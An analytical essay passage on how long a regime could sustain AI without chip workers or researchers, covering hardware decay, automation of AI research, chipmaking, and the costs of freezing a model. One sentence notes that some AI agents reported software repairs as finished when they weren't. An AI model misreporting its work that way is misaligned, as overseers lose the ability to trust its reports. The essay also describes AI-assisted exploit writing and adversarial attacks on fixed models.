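Technicians can also take parts from failed machines. A typical AI server holds eight accelerators. If each accelerator has a 90% chance of surviving some period, 43% of servers will still have all eight working at the end of it. By moving working chips between machines, technicians could fill about 90% of the servers, as long as the chips come out easily and the servers still work. The practical gain would be smaller, because a server with seven working chips is still useful for smaller models.

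Cooler chips seem to last longer. Nvidia identified heat as the main contributor to Titan's failures, and Oak Ridge National Laboratory found that failures also rose with use. An owner could limit each chip's power, spread the work over more chips, or put the heaviest work in the best-cooled racks. It is unclear how much this would help with modern chips, because the Titan evidence comes largely from one defective component. A regime would also be reluctant to run its machines below capacity during unrest, when it would want as much computing power as possible.

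Oak Ridge reduced the harm from GPU failures without preventing any. It changed the order in which the computer assigned nodes so that large and important jobs got the more reliable GPUs. In simulations, this gave those jobs 33% more hours on reliable GPUs. Failures hurt large jobs most because a single one could stop the whole job. By Zimmer and colleagues' figures, a failure would interrupt a job on 4,000 of the old GPUs about every 11 hours.

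Running a trained model needs far fewer chips at a time than training one. At the same failure rate, a copy of a model on eight GPUs would be interrupted about once every 230 days, and a load balancer could send its users to another copy. A fleet in this condition would be nearly useless for training a large model but could still answer questions for years. The freeze therefore makes the stock last longer, because the ruler would not need to train large models, which is the work old hardware does worst.

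### The parts around the chips

The equipment around the chips fails too. Cui and colleagues list eight outages that affected the whole Delta cluster. Three came from the network, two from the file system, two from maintenance and one from a tornado that disturbed the power supply. GPU errors were far more common, but none stopped the whole cluster.

If a server stops for good when its accelerators or another part fails, and nobody replaces parts, the failure rates add together. Suppose accelerator failures disable servers at a rate of 0.09 a year, and failures of power supplies, network cards and other parts do so at 0.05, a number chosen only for illustration. Half the servers would then be gone in about five years instead of 7.7. Technicians with spare power supplies could recover most of the difference, which is one reason the repair workers described earlier matter even more as equipment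 ages.

Pumps, fans, breakers and ordinary cables are easier to replace because many companies make them. Flash drives wear out as computers write to them, but a service that never loads new models writes fairly little apart from its logs. Specialised parts are harder to replace because they fit particular models of chip and only a few companies make them. These include the high-speed links that join accelerators into one machine, the switches that connect them and the cold plates that carry liquid coolant over them. On Delta, the links between GPUs produced an error somewhere in the cluster about every seven hours, and about two thirds of those errors ended in a failed job.

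Most modern chips switch themselves off before they overheat, so a failed cooling pump usually interrupts work without damaging the chips. But an owner who ran short of pumps could have thousands of working chips that couldn't be used.

### Microsoft's undersea data centre

Microsoft tested running servers without repairs. In 2018, as part of a research effort called Project Natick, it sank a sealed steel cylinder full of servers off the Orkney Islands in Scotland. Engineers operated the servers from shore over a cable, and any that failed stayed in place until Microsoft raised the cylinder in the summer of 2020.

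That September, the BBC reported that eight of the 855 servers had failed. Microsoft said the failure rate was one eighth of that on land. Its researchers suspected this was because they had filled the cylinder with dry nitrogen, which is less corrosive than ordinary air, and because no one was inside to knock against the equipment. Titan's resistors corroded in ordinary air, so a regime that kept its spares, or even its working machines, in nitrogen might avoid some corrosion.

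The result suggests that a data centre could run for two years without technicians and lose about 1% of its servers. But these were ordinary cloud servers, which run cooler than racks of AI accelerators and contain fewer delicate connections. The cylinder was also new when it was submerged, and two years is well short of the age at which Titan's troubles began. The result is therefore a poor guide to ageing, and applying the constant-rate formula to it would implausibly leave half the servers working after nearly 150 years.

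Natick tested only the loss of repair crews, since engineers looked after its software the whole time and its electricity came from land. Microsoft said in 2024 that it was no longer building data centres under the sea.

### Russia's Western airliners

Russia's airlines show what happens when owners keep their mechanics but lose the manufacturers' support. After the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Western governments banned the sale of aircraft and parts to Russia, and Boeing and Airbus stopped supporting the jets that carried most of the country's passengers. That summer the Russian government advised airlines to take parts from some aircraft to keep the others flying until at least 2025. In August Reuters reported that Aeroflot was already stripping jets, including an almost new Airbus A350.

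Russia's Western jets kept flying after sanctions began in 2022. Russian airlines carried about 111 million passengers in 2021, 95 million in 2022, and about 111 million again in 2024. Owners who have no alternative keep using equipment far beyond what its makers recommend, so a forecast that an AI stack would fail soon after losing its suppliers could also be wrong.

Russian airlines also get around the ban. Reuters found from customs records that at least $1.2 billion worth of aircraft parts reached them between May 2022 and June 2023, much of it through intermediaries in other countries. The airliners have therefore kept running with their makers' parts, though without their makers' help. A regime that could smuggle in accelerators would have a similar advantage, so the decay formula would overstate its losses.

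The newest aircraft had the most trouble. In autumn 2024 the newspaper Kommersant reported that Russian airlines had grounded 34 of their 66 Airbus A320neo and A321neo jets, mainly because of their engines. These engines need specialised overhauls that Russian workshops could not do. More workshops know the engines on older jets, and more dealers can supply them. AI accelerators are more like the newer engines. Local firms could probably copy a fan or a power cable, but no workshop can rebuild a burned-out chip.

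## Could new models and new chips be made without human engineers?

A regime that wants better AI depends on both AI researchers and chip workers. Researchers at a few companies make new models by writing software and running experiments on existing chips. Designers, toolmakers and factory workers in several countries make the chips. In 2026 AI took on a fast-growing share of the researchers' work, though people still directed it. There are far more chip workers, and they are harder to replace because their work involves physical equipment and they have never written down much of what they know.

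### How many people make a new model

Cotra, in Planned Obsolescence, puts the number of people who advance AI today in the thousands. Google's technical report on its Gemini 2.5 models (2025) lists more than 3,000 contributors. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, listed only about 200 for its R1 model the same year. DeepSeek relied on methods that others had published, so a team cut off from outside research would probably need more people. Even so, the minimum team for a new model seems closer to a few hundred people than to the full staff of the largest laboratories.

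No company has tried Cotra's test, which is to dismiss all technical staff and see whether the company slows by less than a quarter. The evidence from 2026 is about how much research AI does under supervision and how much faster people work with its help, which are easier questions.

### What Anthropic means when it says that Claude "leads" research

In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* The figure comes from an index that rates work on a scale devised by Epoch AI, from level 0, where AI plays no part, to level 5, where it works without any person involved. At level 3, AI can do large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person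 supervises. By August, more than 90% of the work had reached level 3 or 4, and none had reached level 5.

The ratings involve a lot of judgement. Anthropic divided the work into 378 kinds of task and used Claude to rate them, according to Globaia, an organisation that charts global trends. Claude's ratings matched those of Anthropic's staff exactly 59% of the time and came within one level 97% of the time. Two employees who rated the same task agreed exactly only 35% of the time. An error of one level can move a task in or out of the "leads" category, so the 26% could be some way off. The trend is more convincing, because the share rose every month, from 1% in March to 3%, 12%, 14%, 22% and then 26% in August.

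A ruler who took over such a company would still need people to give the instruction and judge the result for every task at level 4, but he might need far fewer of them. In August, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's busiest internal platform, many more than the company has employees.

Epoch AI has also made its own list of more than 60 research tasks and estimated how far AI automates each. It rates AI as already leading in writing and reviewing code, generating training data and launching training runs. People still choose what to work on, decide what to release and divide up the computing power. Epoch AI offers these ratings as best guesses to start a discussion. If they are roughly right, the remaining work is largely that of senior managers. A ruler would want loyal people in those jobs anyway, but he would have difficulty finding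 ones who could tell a promising research direction from a bad one.

### Research tasks that AI can and can't finish alone

OpenAI announced in September that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern". In *Research acceleration* (2026), the company defines this as a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It adds that "people still set our research priorities".

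Even much shorter tasks often needed help. Over half of the tasks of four to eight hours that OpenAI's agents completed successfully had required human intervention, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). Because that share leaves out the failures, the agents must have finished fewer than half of all such tasks unaided. OpenAI's next target is a fully fledged AI researcher by March 2028, and it claims to be "making strong progress", according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

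Agents do best when someone has already decided what counts as success. One benchmark, CORE-Bench, tests whether models can reproduce a published study's results from its original code and data. They succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had reached the top of the scale fifteen months later, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) tested agents on a much less defined task. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on the research questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. Repeating one of the projects with another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, produced a similar outcome. Two projects are very little evidence, and stronger models have come out since July. Still, the agents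 failed at deciding what is worth doing and whether the answer is any good, which Epoch AI and OpenAI also leave to people.

### How much AI speeds up research at Anthropic

The most detailed outside evidence comes from METR, whose staff examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its researchers between 12 August and 29 October. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

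METR's main public evidence is an index that Anthropic builds from benchmark scores, much like Epoch AI's. On this index, the scores of Anthropic's best models, including unreleased ones, rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year afterwards, 1.9 times as fast. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up by October 2026, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), but stressed that this number was very uncertain.

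Anthropic's published estimates had been lower. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, reports that the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, put the speed-up at 1.5 or more, and that the card for the smaller Haiku 5.5 put it at about 1.7. METR's figure is higher mainly because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not released.

Anthropic's public risk report in August described a significant speed-up from AI, but of less than two times. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company was less definite in the private version, where it gave a central estimate of just under two and called a speed-up above two plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97 times. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it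 plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

The factor of two is uncertain for several reasons. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential material and took out most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement. Benchmarks consist of tasks that are easy to check, and progress on messier work may be slower. Progress may also have been unusually slow in the starting period. When METR added other companies' models to the trend, the speed-up fell to 1.4. Anthropic may merely have been catching up with its rivals, or the rivals' earlier models may have been better tuned to the tests, in which case 1.4 is too low.

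METR gave little weight to the highest productivity estimates, which came from informal Slack polls. Employees who used the best internal model reported being, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. But people answered these polls quickly, and a worker who writes code 12 times as fast doesn't make the whole company 12 times as fast if she then has to wait for an experiment to finish.

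### What a speed-up implies about work without people

METR was told that the acceleration came mainly from AI helping researchers, with some signs that fully autonomous contributions would matter more soon. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted many of its conclusions. He summarised one of them as being that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)

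The difference between help and autonomy is easy to express with Cotra's quantities, where $Y$ is output with people and machines, $Y_H$ with people alone and $Y_M$ with machines alone. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, calculated from METR's figures that AI by itself was making progress about 1.7 times as fast. If Anthropic lost its AI tools, its researchers would then keep

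$$\frac{Y_H}{Y} \approx \frac{1}{1.7} \approx 0.59,$$

or 59% of the current pace. Parity would require AI working alone to beat that 59%, and Cotra's dismissal test would require 75%. But METR's data give no estimate of $Y_M$. A large speed-up is compatible with a $Y_M$ of zero, as it is in farming.

The speed-up could reduce the number of researchers a ruler needs. Suppose progress rises with the square root of the number of researchers, so that four times the staff would double the pace. A company whose staff had become 1.7 times as fast could then match its old pace with $1/1.7^2$, or about 35%, of the people. The square root is a guess, but progress probably does rise more slowly than the number of researchers, because they duplicate one another's work and compete for the same chips. A regime satisfied with the pace of 2024 could therefore lose most of its researchers and still get new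 models, provided the right ones stayed.

Whether the remaining third will also become unnecessary depends on why progress sped up. If the cause is AI making better AI, which then does more of the research, the pace will keep rising. The speed-up could also have been a single jump, perhaps caused by one larger training run, and METR's evidence can't distinguish the two. In November, all six of the AI Futures Project's forecasters said they expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed progress. They define this as an AI that can do all of a company's coding and choose research directions as well as its best people. Three months earlier, even the most bullish of them had put the chance of a pace as fast as METR's below 4%. Their forecasts changed this much because of one evaluator's judgement of one company, so they could easily change again.

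Before METR finished its assessment, Cotra expected somewhat slower progress. She thought AI would be able to make some research progress alone within a couple of years, if it couldn't already, would reach parity about two years after that, and would be hindered by people's involvement within another year. After reading her colleagues' findings, she said Anthropic appeared to have crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy.

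### Updating an old model on the chips already installed

A regime can improve its AI a good deal without a full research programme. The simplest update requires no training. Engineers connect the old model to a store of current documents, and software finds the relevant ones and adds them to each request, so the model can answer questions about events after its training. This is ordinary programming, and an AI coding agent could probably do most of it.

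Fine-tuning costs more but is still cheap. In March 2023 a small team at Stanford University turned one of Meta's models into Alpaca, an assistant that followed instructions. They trained it on 52,000 examples for three hours on eight A100s, for less than $100 in computing. Alpaca was tiny by later standards, and fine-tuning a large model would take more machines, but it would still be a small job compared with training one from scratch.

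DeepSeek's R1 was a larger step of the same kind. DeepSeek took a model it had already trained and rewarded it for solving problems correctly, which made it much better at reasoning. The company later reported that this stage cost $294,000 on 512 chips, which implies about 12 days of computing. The starting model had cost about $6 million to train, and neither figure includes salaries or earlier experiments. R1 counts as an advance rather than upkeep because it could do things the starting model couldn't, although it needed no new chips.

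Even a badly worn fleet could complete a run of that size. At the 2017 failure rate of Titan's old GPUs, a job on 512 of them would stop about every three and a half days, so a 12-day run would stop three or four times. Engineers save a training run's progress at intervals, so each stop would set the run back by hours at most.

Fine-tuning also suits AI agents better than most research does, because the owner can define success exactly. If a ministry changes its forms, it can check the updated model against thousands of forms clerks have already processed. The main danger is that training on new material damages older abilities, and an owner who tests only the forms may not notice. Some agents have reported software repairs as finished when they weren't, and similar false reports here would make this problem worse.

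New models can keep improving for some time on old hardware. Epoch AI's researchers estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012. Even a few years of progress at that rate would more than offset the loss of 9% of a fleet's chips each year. But researchers found those savings by running experiments on a fast-growing stock of chips, and they would probably find them more slowly on a shrinking one. A refusal by chip workers would therefore slow the development of new models without stopping it, as long as people or AIs could do the research.

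### What it takes to make a chip

An accelerator passes through several industries before it reaches a data centre. The headcounts in the table are the companies' own figures from around the end of 2024, and they include sales staff and people who work on products other than AI chips.

| Stage | Leading firms | Staff | Could a regime skip it if it only copied an old chip? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia | 36,000 | Yes, if it had the design files |
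| Lithography machines | ASML | 44,000 | Yes, while its existing machines lasted |
| Fabrication | TSMC | 84,000 | No |
| Memory and packaging | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron; TSMC | Tens of thousands | No |
| Server assembly | Foxconn and others | Not available for AI servers alone | Partly, if it put the new chips in old servers |

Nvidia, ASML and TSMC together had about 164,000 employees, compared with the few thousand people who work on a leading company's models. The first figure excludes suppliers of chemicals, silicon wafers and factory equipment other than lithography machines.

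Chip design is the stage that most resembles AI research, because designers work on computers and can check much of their work by simulation. Programs have long arranged the billions of transistors on a chip and tested the circuits for errors. In the next step, which is also mostly computation, engineers work out what pattern to put on a mask, the stencil through which light prints the circuit, so that the circuit prints correctly despite blurring. NVIDIA claims that its own software does this calculation 20% to 50% cheaper or faster than ordinary processors, and that TSMC uses it. The claimed saving is in computing time, not in the number of engineers needed.

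Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML sells, print the finest circuits on chips. Inside each machine, a laser hits about 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second, and extremely smooth mirrors direct the light from the droplets onto the wafer. ASML's engineers install each machine over several months and then help maintain it.

Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese team including former ASML engineers had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine. It could produce EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The government was aiming for working chips by 2028, and people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. China still expected to need years, even with money, engineers and existing machines to study.

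At the factory, workers and machines coat a wafer with light-sensitive material, expose it, etch away the unwanted parts, add new layers and polish the surface, then repeat. An advanced chip goes through roughly a thousand steps over about three months. If each step succeeds independently with probability $p$, the share of chips that survive all $n$ steps is $p^n$. With a thousand steps, a success rate of 99.99% leaves about 90% of the chips working, while 99.9% leaves only 37%. Differences that small determine whether a factory makes money, and engineers spend much of their time finding which step has drifted.

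Robots on overhead rails already carry wafers from machine to machine. TSMC also uses AI to control its processes, inspect wafers and analyse why chips fail, according to NVIDIA. The remaining workers mostly diagnose problems and adjust and repair the machines.

Once a wafer is finished, chipmakers join each processor to stacks of high-speed memory in a single package. Three companies, two of them South Korean, make nearly all of that memory. A regime that controlled a chip factory would still depend on workers at a memory manufacturer, probably in another country.

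A regime that needed only enough chips to replace its losses would save few workers. Suppose it has 100,000 accelerators and loses 9% of them a year. A wafer holds about 60 processors the size of Nvidia's H100, so if half of them work, the regime needs 300 wafers a year. TSMC planned its first Arizona factory to process 20,000 a month, so 300 is less than half a day's output. But the regime would need the whole factory to make any chips, because each wafer has to go through every kind of machine. TSMC expected three Arizona factories to employ about 6,000 people directly, or 2,000 each, which is a rough lower limit on the fabrication crew however few chips the regime wants.

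### The toolmakers' engineers

ASML and other big toolmakers, such as Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, place their own engineers at customers' chip factories to install machines, keep them accurate and replace parts. This gives the toolmakers a check on governments, since a government that seized a factory would not automatically have their cooperation. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML could also disable its machines at TSMC remotely.

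American export rules caused such a withdrawal in October 2022, when they barred US citizens and residents from supporting advanced chip production in China without a licence. Lam Research and KLA pulled their staff out of the factories of YMTC, a Chinese memory chip maker, the Wall Street Journal reported. YMTC kept producing chips. By 2023 another Chinese firm, SMIC, was making fairly advanced processors for Huawei's phones with lithography machines older than EUV. But both companies kept their own engineers, so these cases are evidence only about losing outside help, and older machines may be easier to keep running than EUV ones.

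TSMC's expansion into Arizona is evidence of how much chipmaking depends on experienced people. The company had the money, the designs and identical machines, but it still had to bring in people who knew how to use them. In July 2023 it postponed the start of production there from 2024 to 2025 because it couldn't find enough workers skilled enough to install the equipment, and it sent technicians from Taiwan to help. The New York Times reported a year later that about half of the site's 2,200 employees had come from Taiwan. The factory then did well.

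### Robots that assemble AI servers

Companies have tested robots most openly in server assembly, the last stage. Foxconn, a Taiwanese manufacturer that makes more than 40% of the world's AI servers, has worked with Nvidia to train robots to assemble parts of the GB300 system. The robots worked on test trays, which Nvidia uses to check its computing systems before shipping them. According to ServerNews, they had two main tasks. In one, they installed a power bar (a metal strip that carries current) and fastened it with screws at 16 points. In the other, they plugged in four connectors with cables attached.

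| Task | Success rate | Target | Time | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Installing the power bar | Over 95% | 99.5% | 160 seconds | 124 seconds |
| Plugging in cables | 90–95% | Not published | 40 seconds each, so 160 for four | 72 seconds for four |

If the robots insert each cable correctly 90% to 95% of the time and the power bar 95% of the time, and the errors are independent, they would complete 62% to 77% of trays without a mistake. People would have to fix the rest. Nvidia also has trouble getting two robot arms to work together on the connectors, which is one reason it considers the technology not ready for mass use.

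Nvidia needs adaptable robots partly because its products change so quickly. It makes relatively few trays of each design, so a production line built around fixed movements would not pay for itself. A regime that made the same server for ten years could instead build guides and clamps for that one design and use simple machines that repeat the same motion, as car factories have done for decades.

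Foxconn also planned to have some humanoid robots working on GB300 servers at a new factory in Houston by early 2026, and it hopes to use similar robots at sites in Wisconsin and California, according to Christa's *Humanoid Robots are Set to Assemble Nvidia's GB300 Servers in the USA*. Neither company has published results showing how much the robots can do.

### How soon AI could do without people entirely

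Self-sufficient AI, which could maintain and reproduce itself with no humans alive, would have to manage all these stages and the mines and power plants behind them. Cotra wrote in Planned Obsolescence in January 2026 that such AI might exist within five years and more likely than not would within ten. Timothy B. Lee's median guess is 50 years. He gives it a less than 10% chance of arriving within 20 years and a 10% or 20% chance of never arriving.

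Much of the gap comes from their views on robots. Cotra suspects that humanoid robots are of little use today mainly because the AI that controls them is poor, so better AI could make existing bodies useful quickly. Lee thinks the bodies are inadequate too. Human hands have many touch sensors and move very precisely, and a human body can work for decades. He also notes that robots have spread slowly even after they seemed ready. Starship's delivery robots, which are little more than boxes on wheels, looked close to being everywhere when he wrote about them six years earlier, and they still aren't. He expects it to take 10 to 20 years to go from a humanoid with all of a person's abilities to 100 million or a billion cheap, repairable ones.

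Some arithmetic shows why Lee emphasises repair. Suppose factories make 10,000 humanoids this year and double their output every year, as Cotra suggests one might assume if a clear trend emerged. After ten doublings they would make about 10 million a year. If each robot lasted five years, about 20 million would be in use, in the range of the "millions of bodies" Cotra thinks an AI civilisation would need. If each lasted a week and nobody could repair it, only about 200,000 would be in use.

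Lee also doubts that companies will build general-purpose robots for most jobs. A specialised machine bolted to the floor is usually cheaper and tougher, and a person can bring it parts or repair it. He therefore expects automation to reach 95% or 99% of a job and then stop, with each worker looking after more and more machines. If he is right, chip factories will need far fewer workers but will still need some, and a ruler will still have to control those who remain.

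Cotra says that AI far more intelligent than people might invent an alternative to better robots, such as tiny machines modelled on living cells. Lee accepts that this is possible but thinks it could take decades to develop.

### Could AI learn what chip workers have never written down?

Cotra and Lee also discussed Lee's thought experiment in which everyone who works in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. Lee thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Thousands of people in Taiwan each know something specific, such as which settings stop a particular machine from causing a certain fault. AI systems would also lack this knowledge unless someone had given it to them.

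Cotra replied that companies would have a strong commercial reason to train AI on what the workers do, so the AI would already have learned much of it. She added that AI might become so good at learning that it could start with the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

Her first reply depends on the cooperation of the people who have the knowledge. TSMC could record its engineers' decisions, and its use of AI to control processes and analyse faults probably captures some of them already. But TSMC has good reason to keep those records to itself. A regime without access to them would have to find experienced workers willing to teach its machines. Engineers who wanted to keep their leverage could therefore refuse to train their replacements, as well as refuse to work.

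Lee questioned whether there was a commercial reason to run chip factories without workers. If a factory ran no faster without them, its owner would save only their wages, which are small compared with the cost of the machines. Cotra answered that the gain would come from building more factories. AI companies already want more chips than TSMC can make, and the shortage of trained people limits how fast it can expand. The experience in Arizona supports her point about the shortage, but it also supports Lee's view that the shortage is of expertise that is hard to pass on.

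Trial and error is slow in chip-making when a wafer takes three months to finish. An AI that had to wait for completed chips could run only about four rounds of experiments a year. It could shorten this by testing a few steps at a time and running many variations at once, as human engineers do. But more intelligence would speed up chip-making much less than software, where a test may take minutes. An AI as good as the best engineers, with working machines to practise on, seems unlikely to need decades, but a few years of poor output is plausible.

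### Why research may be automated first

Cotra expects AI research to be automated before AI production. AI companies work in software, they can measure their progress quickly, and their staff are automating their own jobs as fast as they can. She thinks the resulting AI systems would learn new skills from far less data than today's, including how to operate robots, mine ores and make chips. The remaining work would then mostly be installing AI in enough places and building enough robots. She doubts that regulation, habit or physical obstacles would delay this by more than a couple of years within the AI industry. If toolmakers or chip factories moved too slowly, she thinks AI companies could build their own.

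Lee's examples suggest a much longer gap, because in all of them the software worked years before the machines were common. The evidence so far fits Cotra's predicted order better than her timing. Under supervision, AI already does most of the work on a quarter of Anthropic's research, while the best published robots for assembling servers still fail to plug in one cable in every ten or twenty. If this order holds, a ruler will for a time be able to get better models without researchers, but will still need the workers of TSMC, ASML and their suppliers to get new chips.

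## What does a regime lose by freezing its AI?

A ruler who stops improving his AI keeps the abilities it already has. How much he loses depends on what he uses it for, because some jobs stay equally hard while others get harder as other people's AI improves.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) describes what a dictator might want from advanced AI, including automated soldiers, police and officials, and surveillance systems that search huge amounts of data for dissenters. He would also have to defend himself against other states. The table sorts these uses by an untested judgement of how well an unchanging model could serve them.

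| Use | What a fixed model can go on doing | What makes the job harder over time |
|---|---|---|
| Administration | Process forms, calculate taxes, answer letters | New laws and events |
| Surveillance | Transcribe calls, match faces, flag known phrases | New slang; people who learn what the system misses |
| Policing | Direct patrols and drones, guard buildings | Protesters who learn its habits or have newer AI |
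| Defence against other states | Hold off an opponent who hasn't improved | Every improvement a rival makes |

A regime loses least by freezing its AI in administration, where nobody is trying to beat the system. A tax office that works well this year will work about as well in five years, even if the neighbouring country's is much better by then. In defence, a system that was excellent when the ruler froze it could be useless against an army that has kept improving. Surveillance and policing fall in between, because most people never try to evade the system but the few who do are the ones the ruler worries about most.

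Freezing also keeps surveillance expensive. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and Lock-in*, consider the extreme case of assigning one AI to watch each citizen. They estimate that eight A100 chips, which cost about $10 an hour to rent in 2022, probably provide at least as much computing power as a human brain. At that price, watching one person for a year would cost about $88,000, and watching ten million people almost $900 billion. Finnveden and colleagues expect this to become affordable as computing gets cheaper and AI makes societies richer. A frozen regime would give up much of that gain, so it would have to watch selected people closely and everyone else with cruder software. That may be enough for most purposes, since checking a phone call for suspicious phrases takes far less computing than a human mind.

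### Knowledge that stops at the training date

A language model learns about the world from text its developers collected before training ended. *Mind the Gap* (Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues, 2021) trained models on text up to a certain date and tested how well they predicted later text. The models did worse the later the text was written, and making them larger didn't solve the problem, but updating them with new text helped.

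In *Are LLMs Prescient?*, Dai, Teehan and Ren (2024) tested how well models predicted events, using questions generated from each day's news. Accuracy fell as the models' training data grew older. Giving the models recent articles raised accuracy, but it still declined over time. Connecting an old model to current documents can therefore supply missing facts, but it may not correct the model's outdated sense of what usually happens.

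The second test is closer to an intelligence analyst's work than to a clerk's. If a ministry changes its forms, a model may need only the new instructions. Judging whether a rumour will lead to a riot is harder, because the model has to understand people whose politics, jokes and grievances have changed since its training. Both studies used old models, and newer ones may make better use of the documents they receive.

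A regime that discourages change in general would lose less by freezing its AI. Finnveden and colleagues point out that an institution that stopped social and technological progress altogether would need little continual learning. Few rulers could do this, and none could stop events abroad.

### Opponents who study a model that never changes

Opponents can learn to exploit a fixed AI system, as happened with KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a second program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The second program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. It was not good at Go in general, but it had found positions in which KataGo made serious mistakes. Human experts learned the method and used it to beat KataGo without a computer's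 help.

Updates don't fully solve the problem, since the weakness remained in versions of KataGo that had been trained against the attack. But updating a model at least forces opponents to check whether their old methods still work. Suppose they find 20 reliable tricks a year, and each new model makes the old tricks useless. If the regime introduced a new model every three months, its opponents would never have more than about five working tricks. Against a frozen model, they would have 100 after five years.

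The owner of a frozen model can reduce this number by blocking known tricks with ordinary software around the model, which counts as upkeep. But he has to discover each trick first, and people who have found a way to evade the police are unlikely to report it. Every copy of the model has the same weaknesses, so a trick that works in one city should also work in others.

The researchers could play KataGo as often as they liked, whereas a citizen testing a police system would get few attempts and might go to prison for a failed one. Keeping a frozen model secret therefore protects it, but if a regime used a publicly available model, its opponents could practise on an identical copy.

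### Old software and newer attackers

Upkeep includes closing security holes, which requires someone to write fixes. Volunteers and companies publish fixes for open-source programs such as Linux, and a regime could download them even if its suppliers had cut it off. But it might get no fixes for the software that controls its chips, because that comes from the chipmaker. Installing fixes also carries the usual risk of changing a frozen service.

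Not installing security updates is dangerous because a published fix shows attackers where the flaw is. In May 2017 the WannaCry malware spread through Windows computers that lacked a fix Microsoft had released two months earlier. It disrupted at least 80 of the 236 hospital trusts in England. AI makes such attacks cheaper. In October 2026 Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page reported that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model anyone can download, had turned published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. This cost about $1,000 for each of six releases. A frozen system that never gets the update would stay exposed permanently.

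The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures the length of cybersecurity tasks that AI can complete, based on how long a human expert would need. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) reports that the length of tasks models completed 80% of the time doubled every 4.7 months from late 2024 to February 2026. At this rate it would grow about 34-fold in two years. A regime that prepared its defences against attackers using Claude Sonnet 4.5, which could handle 16-minute tasks, might two years later face attackers whose models could handle nine-hour tasks. AISI cautions that the trend is not a forecast, but the next two leading models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, were well ahead of it.

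In simulated attacks on small company networks, a later version of Mythos Preview completed the attack on one network in six of ten attempts and on a second in three of ten. The attacker started with access to the network and nobody was defending it, so the results are weaker evidence about a well-guarded government system. AISI adds that better AI also helps defenders, and that some defenders have used recent models to find far more of their own weaknesses. A regime that froze its AI would have only its old model to help with defense, while its attackers used new ones.

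A regime with an automated army has more to lose from a cyber-attack than one with human soldiers, because a successful attacker could take control of the army as well as disable it, as MacAskill and Moorhouse note. The ruler could disconnect his systems from outside networks, but the surveillance system needs constant data from phones and cameras, and the police need to receive its results. Finnveden and colleagues are otherwise confident that a dominant power could protect itself, but cybersecurity is their main uncertainty about how far it would need to control everyone else's ability to attack.

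### How soon rivals and free models catch up

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines the results of many tests into a single score for each model. The original GPT-4 scored 126.0 in March 2023. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150.0 when it came out in August 2025, and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.4 in April 2026, so the best score was rising by about 13 points a year between those two releases.

Suppose a regime had frozen GPT-5 on the day of its release. OpenAI had just released open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and the best of them scored only 140.8. By January 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot had published Kimi K2.5, which scored 148.2, and in April its Kimi K2.6 reached 151.6. The regime's model would therefore have lost its lead over open-weight models within eight and a half months. It may have lost it sooner, because each score is uncertain by several points and K2.5 was already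 within that range. If the regime had instead frozen GPT-5.1, which came out in November 2025 with almost the same score as GPT-5, K2.6 would have overtaken it in five months.

Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the leading open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index. Other comparisons produced somewhat different lags.

| Comparison | Date of result | Lag behind the best closed models | Source |
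|---|---|---|---|
| General ability | October 2025 | About 3 months | Epoch AI |
| General ability | May 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Short cybersecurity tasks | July 2026 | 4 months | AISI |
| Simulated attacks on whole networks | July 2026 | Just under 7 months | AISI |
| Understanding photos of furniture assembly | September 2026 | About 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Cybersecurity index | October 2026 | 6–7 months | Epoch AI |
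| Models that fit on a consumer graphics card | August 2025 | A year or less | Epoch AI |

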